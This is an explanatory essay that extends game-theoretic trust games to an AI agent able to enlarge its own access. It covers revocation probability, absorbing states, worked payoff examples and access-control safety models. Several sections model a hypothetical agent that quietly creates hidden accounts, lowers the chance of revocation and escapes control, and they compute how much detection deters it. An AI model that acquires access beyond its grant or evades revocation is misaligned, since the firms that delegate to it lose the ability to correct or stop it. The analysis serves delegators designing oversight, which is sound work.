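# Trust games in which the trustee can enlarge its own options

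## What does a trust game hold fixed?

A trust game is a model from game theory in which one party hands something of value to another, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. Economists have used such games since about 1990 to study lending, employment and trade between strangers, and the same structure fits the delegation of work to software. Suppose a firm gives an AI agent an account on its billing system to send invoices. The firm is the delegator, which hands over authority, and the agent is the trustee, which receives it. The agent honours the trust by sending correct invoices and abuses it by diverting a payment, and the firm can close the account if it finds something wrong. So far this is an ordinary trust game. But suppose the agent can also use the account to get into others, either by registering a new user or by finding a password in an old message and logging in to the payments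 system. The agent could then still have access after the firm closes the original account.

The standard games leave no room for that last step, and their construction explains why.

### The binary game

The economist David Kreps described the simplest version in 1990. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019), in *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of the experimental literature, give his payoffs:

| Delegator | Trustee | Delegator receives | Trustee receives |
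|---|---|---|---|
| Does not trust | (no move) | $0 | $0 |
| Trusts | Honours | $10 | $10 |
| Trusts | Abuses | −$5 | $15 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. The trustee moves last. Once trusted, it gets $15 if it abuses the trust and $10 if it doesn't, so it abuses. The delegator foresees this and does not trust, because trusting would lose it $5 and not trusting leaves it with $0. Both end with nothing, although each would have received $10 if the delegator had trusted and the trustee had not abused that trust. This solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan remains its best one from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

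Only the order of the payoffs matters. The delegator must prefer honoured trust to no trust, and no trust to abused trust; the trustee must prefer abuse to honouring, and honouring to no trust. The difficulty comes from the trustee's payoffs, which violate what may be called the loyalty condition. This condition requires that honouring trust be worth at least as much to the trustee as its best abuse, and here honouring is worth $5 less. Kreps's trustee has only one way to abuse trust, so the word "best" makes no difference yet.

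Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also use four features from the sociologist James Coleman's definition of a trust situation. The delegator trusts voluntarily; time passes between its choice and the trustee's; the trustee can honour or abuse trust only if the delegator has trusted it; and abuse leaves the delegator worse off than if it had never trusted. On this definition, the trustee's opportunity comes entirely from the delegator's act. The invoicing agent's initial opportunity also comes from the delegator's act, but its second account comes from something the agent did itself.

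If a delegator believes that the trustee will honour its trust with probability p, trusting is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive when p exceeds one third. People seem to want better odds than the money alone would justify. In an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi review, participants demanded a higher chance of a good outcome when another person's choice decided it than when a lottery with the same payoffs did. The delegator can calculate what trusting is worth only if it knows the worst outcome, which in Kreps's game is a loss of $5.

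### The investment game

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) replaced the yes-or-no choice with amounts of money. Two players each start with $10. The first sends any part of it to the second, the experimenter triples what is sent, and the second returns as much or as little as they like. The pair plays once, under complete anonymity, so reputation, contracts and threats of punishment cannot explain what happens. Backward induction predicts that the second player will return nothing and that the first will therefore send nothing.

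In the experiment, however, 30 of the 32 senders sent money, according to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in EconPort's online economics handbook. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five senders sent the whole $10. Of the 28 receivers whose partner had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. Senders of $5 got back $7.17 on average and senders of $10 got back $10.20, but across all senders the average loss was about 50 cents. In a second treatment, the experimenters showed new players a summary of these results. Senders then sent slightly more, $5.36 on average, and gained an average of $1.10, though the increase in what they got back was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The loss in the original treatment seems more typical, since Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that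 senders also lost money on average in many later experiments.

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders sent half their endowment. *The determinants of trust* cites that figure beside its own large samples from six OECD countries, where people sent 6 units out of 10 and returned 34 per cent of what they could have returned. When the experimenter triples the transfer, a return of one third leaves the sender even. The averages depend a good deal on procedure. People sent less when they faced a simulated counterpart, and receivers returned less when the multiplier was lower, although *Trust games* found that the double-blind protocol of the original experiment made no significant difference. Johnson and Mislin's earlier version of the analysis, *Cultures of Kindness*, covered 84 replications. It found study averages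 from 31 to 76 per cent of the endowment and attributed about 40 per cent of the variance in amounts sent to experimental protocol.

Some of what senders give in a trust game is generosity. When Cox ran a version in which the receiver could return nothing, senders still gave $3.63 on average, compared with $5.97 in the trust game, as Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report. The difference is a better measure of trust than the $5.97 alone. It may not be reliable, though, because FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2026 repeat of Cox's experiment that replicated one finding but not another.

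So people trust more, and repay more, than backward induction predicts for selfish players. It is doubtful how far this applies to the invoicing agent. Receivers in these experiments could only divide a sum whose size both sides knew, and no sender in the original experiment could lose more than $10. The experiments did not measure how much people would send to a receiver who could also withdraw money from their bank account.

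A simulation shows the same dependence. *Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) derives a rule for how much a delegator should send to a trustee with settled habits. The rule multiplies the share the trustee returns when it returns anything, the probability that it returns anything, and the factor by which the transfer grows. The delegator should send everything if the product exceeds 1 and nothing if it is below 1. The simulated delegators learned this by trial and error, coming to send nothing when the product was 0.75 and everything when it was 1.5. They had 20,000 trials in which to learn, and the trustee's rule of response never changed. If the trustee had acquired a new way to respond at trial 15,000, the delegators could have learned little about it from the earlier trials.

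### Repetition and the power to stop

Repeating the game can make trust rational even between selfish players. Let the delegator follow a simple policy, which game theorists call a grim trigger: trust in every round until the first abuse, and never again afterwards. The trustee weighs future payoffs by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so that a dollar next round is worth δ dollars now. With the payoffs in the table, honouring for ever is worth

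10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

Abusing now pays $15 and nothing in later rounds, because the delegator stops delegating. Honouring is therefore at least as good when 10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15, or δ ≥ 1/3. A trustee with δ = 0.5 honours because $20 is more than $15, while one with δ = 0.2 abuses because $12.50 is less than $15. In general, if honouring pays h each round and a single abuse pays c, the condition is δ ≥ 1 − h/c. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a summary of the chapter in which Kreps proposed the game, uses payoffs of 1 and 2, which give a threshold of one half.

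This argument depends on the trustee's payoffs being zero after an abuse, which holds only because the delegator can cut the trustee off immediately and without its consent. Revocation means taking back delegated authority so that the trustee can no longer act on it. Let r, the revocation probability, be the chance that revocation succeeds once the trustee has abused its authority. The repeated trust game implicitly sets r to 1.

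Economists have long recognised that repetition does not always sustain trust. In theory, it fails when the players know which round is last. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) describes a ten-round game in which the trustee can keep everything in round ten without punishment, so the delegator should send nothing in that round. Round nine then becomes the last round that counts, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, but in practice players still invest substantial sums. If there is no last round, trust is only one of many equilibria; another is for the delegator never to trust because it expects abuse.

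To stop trusting a cheat, a delegator must also be able to identify the cheat. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, paired players at random in each round, so someone who had lost money to a cheat could not recognize that player later. The rates of trust and repayment were both about one third, and knowing when the game would end made little difference, contrary to the theory. Both rates rose when delegators were given a full record of the trustee's past choices. They also rose when delegators could buy the record for a small fee, although only about a quarter did so and trustees could not tell which ones had.

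*The Trust Paradox* (James 2001) surveys four remedies: repetition, changed preferences, explicit contracts and implicit contracts. Each takes the trustee's options as given and is meant to change the trustee's incentives so that honouring trust is the more attractive choice.

### Four fixed features

In all of these games, then, four things stay as they were at the start:

- The trustee's option set, which is everything it is able to do at a given moment, whether or not it is allowed to. Kreps's trustee has two moves, and a receiver in the investment game can divide the money received. Nothing the trustee does in one round gives it a further move in the next.
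- The delegator's power to stop. In the repeated game it can refuse the next round whatever has happened in earlier ones.
- The stakes. An abuse pays the trustee $15 and costs the delegator $5 in round one and in round fifty. In the investment game the amount at risk varies, but the delegator chooses it.
- Both players' knowledge of the other three. Experimenters explain the rules before play begins, and researchers who test language models have kept the practice: the prompts in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tell each agent what kind of horizon the game has and what the discount factor is.

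Theorists have relaxed the assumption about knowledge by making the delegator uncertain about the trustee's motives or actions. In *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), the buyer does not know what kind of seller it faces, and so does not know how much the seller gains by cheating. In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025), neither player sees what the other has decided, and the equilibrium is still to send and return nothing. In both papers, the delegator still knows which moves the trustee has.

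The centipede game, to which *Kreps (1990)* likens the repeated trust game, may look like an exception because its stakes grow. Two players take turns over two piles of money, say $4 and $1. On each turn, a player can either take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pile to the other player, or pass, which doubles both piles and gives the other player the turn. Suppose there are six turns, and the other player gets the larger pile if the player on the sixth turn passes too. Taking on the sixth turn yields twice as much as passing, so that player takes. The player on the fifth turn foresees this and takes first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. The first player therefore takes $4 on the opening move and leaves $1, although six passes would have raised the piles to $256 and $64.

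As the stakes grow in the centipede game, each player has more to lose from the other's next move, much like a firm that hands its agent larger and larger invoices. But the options are the same on every turn, take or pass. Passing never gives the other player a third option or removes the passer's own next turn while the game continues, and both players can draw the whole game tree before they begin.

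### Recoverable and irreversible situations

A situation is recoverable if the delegator can still end the delegation and limit the loss. It is irreversible if nothing the delegator can do would restore its control. This distinction doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If a firm loses $50,000 to a diverted payment and then shuts the agent out, its situation was recoverable, even if it never gets the money back. A firm that has lost nothing may already be in an irreversible situation if its agent holds the only working administrator password and can block every attempt to replace it.

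Two changes can make abuse more attractive to the trustee, and each can occur without the other. First, the trustee may gain options while revocation stays as easy as before. If the invoicing agent registers a second account in the firm's central directory, it can do more than before and may gain more from its best abuse, but an administrator can still disable both accounts at once. Second, the delegator may lose the power to revoke while the trustee gains no options. Suppose the firm has let its billing staff go, and the one person who knew how to shut the agent off has left. The agent can still only send invoices, and a single diverted payment is worth no more to it than before. But its payoffs after an abuse are no longer zero, because it can divert a payment this month and still have the chance to divert another next month.

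If the agent opens an account outside the directory without the firm's knowledge, it both expands its option set and lowers r. The firm keeps calculating with the old option set and the old r.

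## What changes when the trustee can enlarge its own options?

When players' actions today change what they can do tomorrow, they are in a stochastic game. A firm that keeps using its agent's old option set and the old r is working out its best move for a different game. Some stochastic games also contain states that nobody can leave.

### Games that change during play

A stochastic game is always in one of several states. The state determines each player's options and payoffs, and the players' choices, sometimes together with chance, determine the next state. Shapley introduced the idea in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe it in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game.

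*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) defines a stochastic game by its players, its states, the actions each player has in each state, the payoffs, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. Because the actions depend on the state, a player's options can grow when the state changes. When the invoicing agent finds the password to the payments system, the game moves to a state where the agent can log in there as well.

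An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state. Powell (2004) points out in *The Inefficient Use of Power* that the payoff a player can guarantee itself from now on is therefore the same in every round. With several states, this payoff can rise or fall from one round to the next, and Powell uses large, rapid shifts of this kind to explain why some bargains between rivals break down.

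Shapley's original games had some chance of ending at every step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). This suggests that a discount factor δ of 0.9 can also describe a game with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each period.

A changing game can make cooperation easier. Hilbe and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit b. In their stochastic version, the benefit is b₁ if both players cooperated in the previous round and a smaller b₂ otherwise. They examined win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy in which a player cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. This strategy is stable in an ordinary repeated game when b ≥ 2c, and in the stochastic game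 when 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. If c is 1, b₁ is 1.8 and b₂ is 1.2, both benefits are too small for stability in an ordinary repeated game, but the strategy is stable in the stochastic game because 2b₁ − b₂ is 2.4. Martin Nowak, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *studying games to understand the evolution of cooperation* (2018) that a defector loses twice, because the opponent retaliates and the next game is worth less.

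In another version, any defection could move the players to a state with no further profitable interaction. This rule also promoted cooperation, and its effect is close to that of successful revocation in a trust game. But the defector ends up in a worse game in both versions, while an agent that has found a second password ends up in a better one, at least from its own point of view. The feedback that helped Hilbe's players therefore works against the delegator.

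### States that nobody can leave

*Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) defines an absorbing state as one that the game stays in with probability 1, whatever the players do. Payoffs may continue once the players reach such a state, but the game is strategically over, as *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (2023) notes. A firm is in an absorbing state if its agent has permanently locked it out, or if it has shut the agent off and will never use it again, though it would much prefer the second.

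The classic example is the Big Match, which *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) traces to a 1957 paper by Gillette. In each round, player 1 either stops the game or lets it continue, while player 2 chooses left or right. If player 1 stops, it receives 1 in every round from then on if player 2 chose left in that round, and 0 if player 2 chose right. If player 1 lets the game continue, it receives 0 for left and 1 for right, and they play again. Player 2 can hold the average payoff to one half by tossing a coin each round. Player 1 can get as close to one half as it likes, but only by keeping a running count of player 2's past choices. If its chance of stopping is constant or depends only on the round number, it cannot guarantee itself anything above zero in the long run. A record of the trustee's past choices can similarly help a delegator decide when to revoke permanently, although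 a delegator and a trustee, unlike the players in the Big Match, do not have completely opposed interests.

Few real situations satisfy the definition exactly. The locked-out firm, for example, may persuade a court or its software supplier to restore its access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similarly strict test for the permanent disempowerment of humans. People must lose their influence and permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control would not be enough.

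Absorbing states also weaken the argument that patience sustains cooperation. Folk theorems for repeated games show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, note that the folk theorems for stochastic games rely on assumptions that rule out several absorbing states with different equilibrium payoffs. They construct a game with four such states in which the second player can get a payoff of one half in equilibrium if some whole power of the discount factor equals exactly one half. At any other discount factor, however close to 1, the second player gets nothing. The example is artificial, but it means we can't assume that a more patient trustee will be more loyal.

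### A worked example

The following game and its round numbers are invented for illustration. In each period, the delegator first continues or revokes the trust. If the delegator continues, the trustee honours or abuses it. After an abuse, the delegator tries to revoke the trust and succeeds with probability r.

| Event | Trustee receives | Delegator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator revokes before any abuse | 0 from then on | 0 from then on |
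| Trustee honours | 1 this period | 1 this period |
| Trustee abuses | 3 this period | −5 this period |
| Revocation succeeds after abuse | 0 in every later period | 0 in every later period |
| Revocation fails after abuse | 2 in every later period | −3 in every later period |

The game has two absorbing states, one in which the delegator has revoked and one in which the trustee has escaped. The discount factor is 0.9.

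Honouring for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the trustee. Abuse is worth 3 now and, if revocation fails, 2 in every later period. Those later payments are worth 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18, and the trustee gets them with probability 1 − r. The loyalty condition is therefore

10 ≥ 3 + 18(1 − r), or r ≥ 11/18, which is about 0.61.

If r is always 0.9, abuse is worth only 4.8 to the trustee, so it honours. Both players then get 10, so the delegator is right to continue.

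With r at 0.9, the trustee would still prefer to honour even if it found a way to raise its gain from a single abuse from 3 to as much as 8.2. A second account in the firm's own directory would therefore not make the invoicing agent disloyal, as long as the extra money the agent could divert was modest. If r fell below 0.61, the agent would become disloyal even if its gain from a single abuse stayed at 3.

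Patience helps less than in the repeated game. With discount factor δ, the condition for loyalty becomes r ≥ 1/δ − 1/2, so a trustee with δ = 0.99 is loyal if r is at least 0.51. No amount of patience makes a trustee loyal when r is below one half, because an extremely patient trustee cares only about its long-run average payoff, which is 1 if it honours and 2(1 − r) if it abuses.

The permanence of escape matters a great deal. If the delegator could instead try again after every period, each time with the same chance r of regaining control, abuse would be worth 3 + 1.8(1 − r) / (0.1 + 0.9r), and the trustee would be loyal whenever r was at least 0.14. A delegator with a one in five chance of success per attempt could rely on the trustee's self-interest if the delegator had unlimited attempts, but not if it had only one.

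It also matters who profits from the irreversible state. Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, models one party that extracts value from another that cannot leave, such as a powerful state and its client. If the exploiter extracts too much, the client collapses and the exploiter loses all future extraction. Kirk proves that if the loss from collapse is large enough and a safe level of extraction exists, the exploiter never risks collapse in equilibrium, though it may extract up to the limit. Kirk adds a penalty for collapse and makes it as large as necessary, so the restraint follows almost directly from the assumption, but the assumption is reasonable for some trustees. An agent that needed the firm's computers to run would gain little by bankrupting the firm. In the worked example, the trustee receives 2 per period after escaping,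 twice what it earns by honouring. If it received no more than 7/9 (about 0.78), it would honour even if r were zero.

### How a known decline unravels trust

Suppose both players know that r will be 0.9 in the first period, 0.8 in the second, 0.7 in the third and 0.6 from the fourth period on. Pre-emptive revocation, which means revoking before any abuse because revocation will be harder later, always works.

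In the fourth period, abuse is worth 10.2 to the trustee and honouring is worth at most 10, so the trustee abuses. The delegator would lose 15.8 by continuing, so it revokes at the start of that period. This makes the third period the trustee's last. Honouring is then worth only 1 and abuse 8.4, so the trustee abuses in the third period instead. The delegator foresees this too and revokes at the start of the third period. The same reasoning moves the abuse back to the second period and then to the first.

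| Period | r | Trustee honours | Trustee abuses | Delegator's payoff from abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | at most 10 | 10.2 | −15.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 8.4 | −13.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 6.6 | −10.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.8 | −7.7 |

So the delegator never delegates anything, even though trust would have held if r had stayed constant at 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7. Trust fails because of a 0.2 difference in the trustee's payoffs in a period that play never reaches. If r stopped falling at 0.7, the loyalty condition would hold in every period and trust could survive.

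Once the trustee knows when the delegator will revoke, the reliability of revocation before then hardly matters. Even if r were 1 until the third period, the trustee would get 3 for abuse in that period and 1 for honouring. The result would be the same if r were not due to fall to 0.6 until the hundredth period, though the argument would take ninety-nine steps.

A delegator that does not know about the decline continues in every period, so the trustee does best to wait. The trustee honours three times and abuses in the fourth period, which is worth about 10.1 to it, compared with 4.8 for abusing at once. The delegator receives 1 in each of the first three periods and has no reason to complain during them, but the whole arrangement is worth about −8.8 to it.

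#### Do players reason backward?

People probably would not carry the argument all the way back. The closest evidence comes from prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round, where backward induction also predicts that nobody will ever cooperate. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) pooled earlier experiments, ran a new one, and found that initial cooperation depended significantly on the parameters of the game, contrary to the theory. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites human experiments in which cooperation declined over the game, but 10 to 20 per cent of players typically still cooperated in the final round.

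Language models vary more. The same paper analyses 7,668 ten-round sequences and finds that some models still cooperate most of the time in the last round, when the other player can no longer punish them. In their reasoning traces, these models refer to fairness and mutual benefit. They may value cooperation for its own sake or simply not apply backward induction, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a delegator because a model of the second kind might begin to abuse trust as it became better at planning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives some reason for concern. None of the fairly small models it tested reasoned backward from the last round, though one with 32 billion parameters did cooperate more when the game had no fixed end. According to the paper, larger models in another benchmark did defect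 in the last round.

These tests are easy to misread. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated between 89 and 95 per cent of the time over fifteen rounds. The first version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction prediction of no cooperation, but the prompts had not told the models when the game would end. The revised version withdraws the comparison because continued cooperation can be rational when the end is unknown.

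Some theorists doubt that backward induction is the right standard even for rational players. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a different equilibrium, in which each player chooses a single probability of following the grim trigger and applies it at every point in the game, so a player cannot plan to defect only in the last round. If mutual cooperation pays 1 per round, mutual defection pays 0 and defecting against a cooperator pays 3, full cooperation is an equilibrium in any game of five rounds or more. This may be a good description of players who act out of habit, but it gives less reassurance about a trustee that can plan to defect in a particular round.

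### When the trustee lowers r itself

So far r has fallen for reasons outside the trustee's control. Now let r stay at 0.9 unless the trustee takes a hidden step to lower it, such as creating an account that the firm's administrator cannot see. The trustee honours in the period in which it takes the step, and so receives 1. With probability d, the delegator detects the step before the next period and revokes pre-emptively. Otherwise the trustee abuses in the next period, when r has fallen to r′. The plan is worth

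1 + 0.9(1 − d)(3 + 18(1 − r′)),

and the trustee prefers to go on honouring if this is no more than 10. For a cut to 0.6, the condition is 1 + 9.18(1 − d) ≤ 10, so a detection chance of about 2 per cent is enough. For a cut to zero, the condition is 1 + 18.9(1 − d) ≤ 10, and the delegator needs a detection chance of about 52 per cent.

These figures assume that revocation always succeeds once the delegator has found the hidden account. That is optimistic, since the account is meant to make revocation harder. The last column of the table instead assumes that revocation after detection succeeds only with the new probability r′, and that the trustee escapes if revocation fails.

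| r after the hidden step | Value of abuse in the next period | Detection chance needed if revocation is then certain | Detection chance needed if revocation then works with probability r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.2 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 17% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 15.6 | 36% | no chance is high enough |
| 0 | 21 | 52% | no chance is high enough |

For cuts to below 0.5, even certain detection fails to deter if it comes after the step has taken effect, because the delegator can then do too little in response. A firm that reviews its agent's accounts once a month may therefore get much less protection than one that requires an administrator to approve each new account, even if the monthly review misses nothing.

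The hidden step also shows why the loyalty condition refers to the trustee's *best* abuse. When r is 0.9, immediate abuse is worth 4.8 and the trustee appears safely loyal. But if the trustee can cut r to zero without any risk of detection, its best plan is worth 19.9.

### When the delegator does not know the trustee

The trustee's payoffs may also be unknown. Suppose that the trustee is either loyal, and will honour for ever, or certain to abuse trust at once. A loyal trustee is worth 10 to the delegator. A disloyal one costs it 5 immediately and, if revocation fails, 3 in every later period, which comes to 27 more. If p is the probability that the trustee is loyal, delegating is worthwhile when

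10p ≥ (1 − p)(5 + 27(1 − r)).

| r | Expected loss if the trustee is disloyal | Required probability of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 7.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 32 | 0.76 |

When r is 1, the delegator needs the same confidence as in Kreps's one-shot game, one third, because the two possible outcomes are again 10 and −5. If revocation is impossible, the delegator has to be more than twice as confident.

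A mistake about r can therefore hurt the delegator as much as a mistake about the trustee's character. A delegator that believes the trustee has a 50% chance of being loyal and that r is 0.9 expects to gain 1.15 by delegating. If r is actually zero, it should expect to lose 11, even if the trustee's motives are the same.

Assuming that a disloyal trustee abuses trust at once keeps the calculation simple. In practice, a disloyal trustee might honour trust until r had fallen, and the delegator would then learn little from its good behaviour.

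### Which results depend on the assumptions?

The loyalty threshold of 0.61 and the table of required trust depend on the payoffs and on escape being permanent, but not on a known decline or on pre-emptive revocation. Other payoffs would give different thresholds, but a lower r would still make abuse more attractive whenever the trustee gained from escape, and would still require more confidence whenever escape harmed the delegator.

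The unravelling is more fragile, because it needs a decline whose date both players know. Suppose instead that in each period there is a constant chance that r will drop from 0.9 to 0.6 in the next, and that both players see the drop when it happens. The delegator then revokes in time, but the trustee never knows which period will be its last. Honouring remains better than abuse as long as the chance of a drop is no more than about 12 per cent per period. The risk makes the future count for somewhat less, just as the chance of ending does in Shapley's games. So trust can survive a drop that the players expect in eight or nine periods, but not one that they know will come in the hundredth.

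If only the trustee can see the drop, it honours trust until the drop and abuses it afterwards. Delegation is then worthwhile only if the chance of a drop is below about 7 per cent per period.

More surprisingly, certain pre-emptive revocation protects the delegator from the final abuse but also removes the trustee's reason to behave well before then. Suppose instead that the delegator could not withdraw until the trustee had abused its trust. In the known decline, the trustee would then have reason to wait until r reached 0.6, and would honour in every period before that. With only three such periods, the delegator would still lose about 8.8 overall. With nine or more, it would come out ahead, though only barely at nine, and would do better than a delegator that was free to leave and therefore never began. Few firms would accept these terms, however, if they knew that the trustee would betray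 them in the tenth period.

In a perhaps more realistic intermediate case, pre-emptive revocation succeeds only with the current probability r, and the trustee escapes if it fails. Cooperation still unravels under the original decline of 0.1 per period, but the trustee now gains only 0.2 at each step by abusing one period earlier. If r fell by more than 1/9 per period, the trustee would rather wait, because the delegator's attempt to revoke might fail. A delegator facing a decline from 0.9 to 0.75 to 0.6 would still refuse to start, because it would foresee that it might be unable to revoke later.

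Adding a second trustee changes the results only if it changes r. Suppose a second agent, independent of the first, has a chance q of blocking an escape after the delegator's own attempt has failed. The chance of escape then falls from 1 − r to (1 − r)(1 − q). If r is 0.6, a q of 3 per cent is enough to restore loyalty, but if r is zero, q has to be at least 61 per cent. If the two agents cooperate, the second doesn't help and may make revocation harder. Replacing the trustee before r falls doesn't solve the problem of a known decline either, because each successor would know when it would be removed and would do better to abuse trust in its first period.

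## Can a delegator work out in advance what a delegate will be able to do?

The calculations so far used an assumed figure for the trustee's best abuse. To find that figure, a delegator has to know what the trustee can do now and what it will be able to do later. On a computer, many of these options are access rights, such as the right to read a file or make a payment, and computer scientists have studied since the 1970s whether anyone can predict how such rights will spread. A quick test can predict this for some simple sets of rules, but no test works for every set. Access rights are also only part of what a trustee can do.

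### Rights as a table

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer system by its access matrix. The rows are subjects, which are active parties such as users or running programs. The columns are objects, which include files and the subjects themselves. Each cell lists the rights one subject has over one object. In the paper's example, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe execute one and read the other.

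| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | none | none | own | own |
| **Joe** | none | none | execute | read |

A command changes the matrix after checking that certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In Sam and Joe's system, anyone can create a file and so become its owner. An owner can give other people the right to read, write or execute the file, or take that right back.

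The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. A delegator would ask whether its agent could ever obtain the right to make payments. Since an owner can always grant a right to others, Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before asking this question. Once Sam is deleted, Joe can never obtain the right to write to Data or pass on his right to read it, because only an owner can grant rights and no command transfers ownership.

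### Why no test works for every system

Sam and Joe's system has so few commands that the answer is easy to see. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every matrix and every set of commands. They did this by showing that the commands of an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape.

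Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself. The subject at the machine's current position also has a right named after the machine's current state. Each of the machine's rules becomes a command. Suppose the machine, on reading X in state q, writes Y, moves one cell left and enters state p. The matching command checks that the current subject has the rights q and X, replaces them with Y, and gives p to the subject on its left. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

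The right named after the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine ever reaches its final state. Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm can do this.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither overturns the main theorem. They also proved that the more specific question a delegator would ask, whether a particular subject can get a particular right over a particular object, is undecidable too. The safety question remains undecidable even if deleting rights is forbidden, according to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, which draws on later work by Harrison and Ruzzo.

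The theorem rules out a single algorithm for all systems, but it does not rule out an answer for a particular system, which is all a delegator needs. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but people can still prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own objects. They give an algorithm for deciding safety in one well-known scheme of this kind, and its running time grows with the cube of the input size.

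Harrison and colleagues found a decidable case, in which each command performs only one operation. A command can then create an object or enter a right, but not both, so creating an object gives nobody rights over it. New objects are therefore of little use for spreading rights, which limits the number of steps a test has to consider. With g kinds of right, S subjects and O objects, the shortest route to a right that was absent at the start has at most g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 steps. For a system with four kinds of right and a matrix the size of Sam and Joe's, that is 61. The researchers admit that this case is not very realistic. Even Sam's command for creating a file performs two operations, because it also makes him the owner, and an agent that registers an account usually gets control of it in the same way.

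The question is also decidable if nothing new can be created, but it is then PSPACE-complete. Any algorithm for it therefore probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, fixed a small set of rules for which they could answer the question quickly. They noted that even simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, treated the case in which every party is active.

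The take-grant model represents a system as a network. An arrow from one party to another shows what rights the first has over the second. Two of these rights, take and grant, allow other rights to spread. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules:

- **Take:** a party with a take right over another can copy any right that the other has.
- **Grant:** a party with a grant right over another can give it any right that the first party has.
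- **Create:** a party can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a party can give up rights that it has itself.

The last rule does not let a delegator cancel a right that the agent has over a third party, so the basic model has no revocation. In Sam's system, by contrast, an owner can withdraw another user's rights.

If every party is active, one party can obtain a right when another already has it and an unbroken chain of take or grant arrows joins the two. The arrows can point in either direction, provided everyone along the chain cooperates. Extra conditions apply if the chain passes through passive objects such as files. The time needed to check these conditions grows in proportion to the number of parties and arrows. Bishop points out in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that this remains true even if the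 parties can create any number of new objects.

### A right that nobody meant to give

Suppose a delegator starts with every right over an agent, a helper program and a payments account. The delegator gives the agent a take right over the helper, so that the agent can use the helper's access to customer records. A month later, the delegator gives the helper the right to pay from the account, because the helper now has to issue refunds.

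Each decision is reasonable, and neither gives the agent the right to make payments. But the agent can now take that right from the helper in one step. If the delegator had run the test before the second grant, it would have found the problem, because the agent and the helper were already connected.

Now suppose the delegator had set up the connection the other way round. The helper supervises the agent and has a take right over it, while the agent has no rights over the helper. This looks safer, but four steps are enough to give the agent the right to pay:

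| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| The agent creates a mailbox and has take and grant rights over it | Create |
| The helper takes the grant right over the mailbox from the agent | Take |
| The helper gives the mailbox its right to pay from the account | Grant |
| The agent takes the right to pay from the mailbox | Take |

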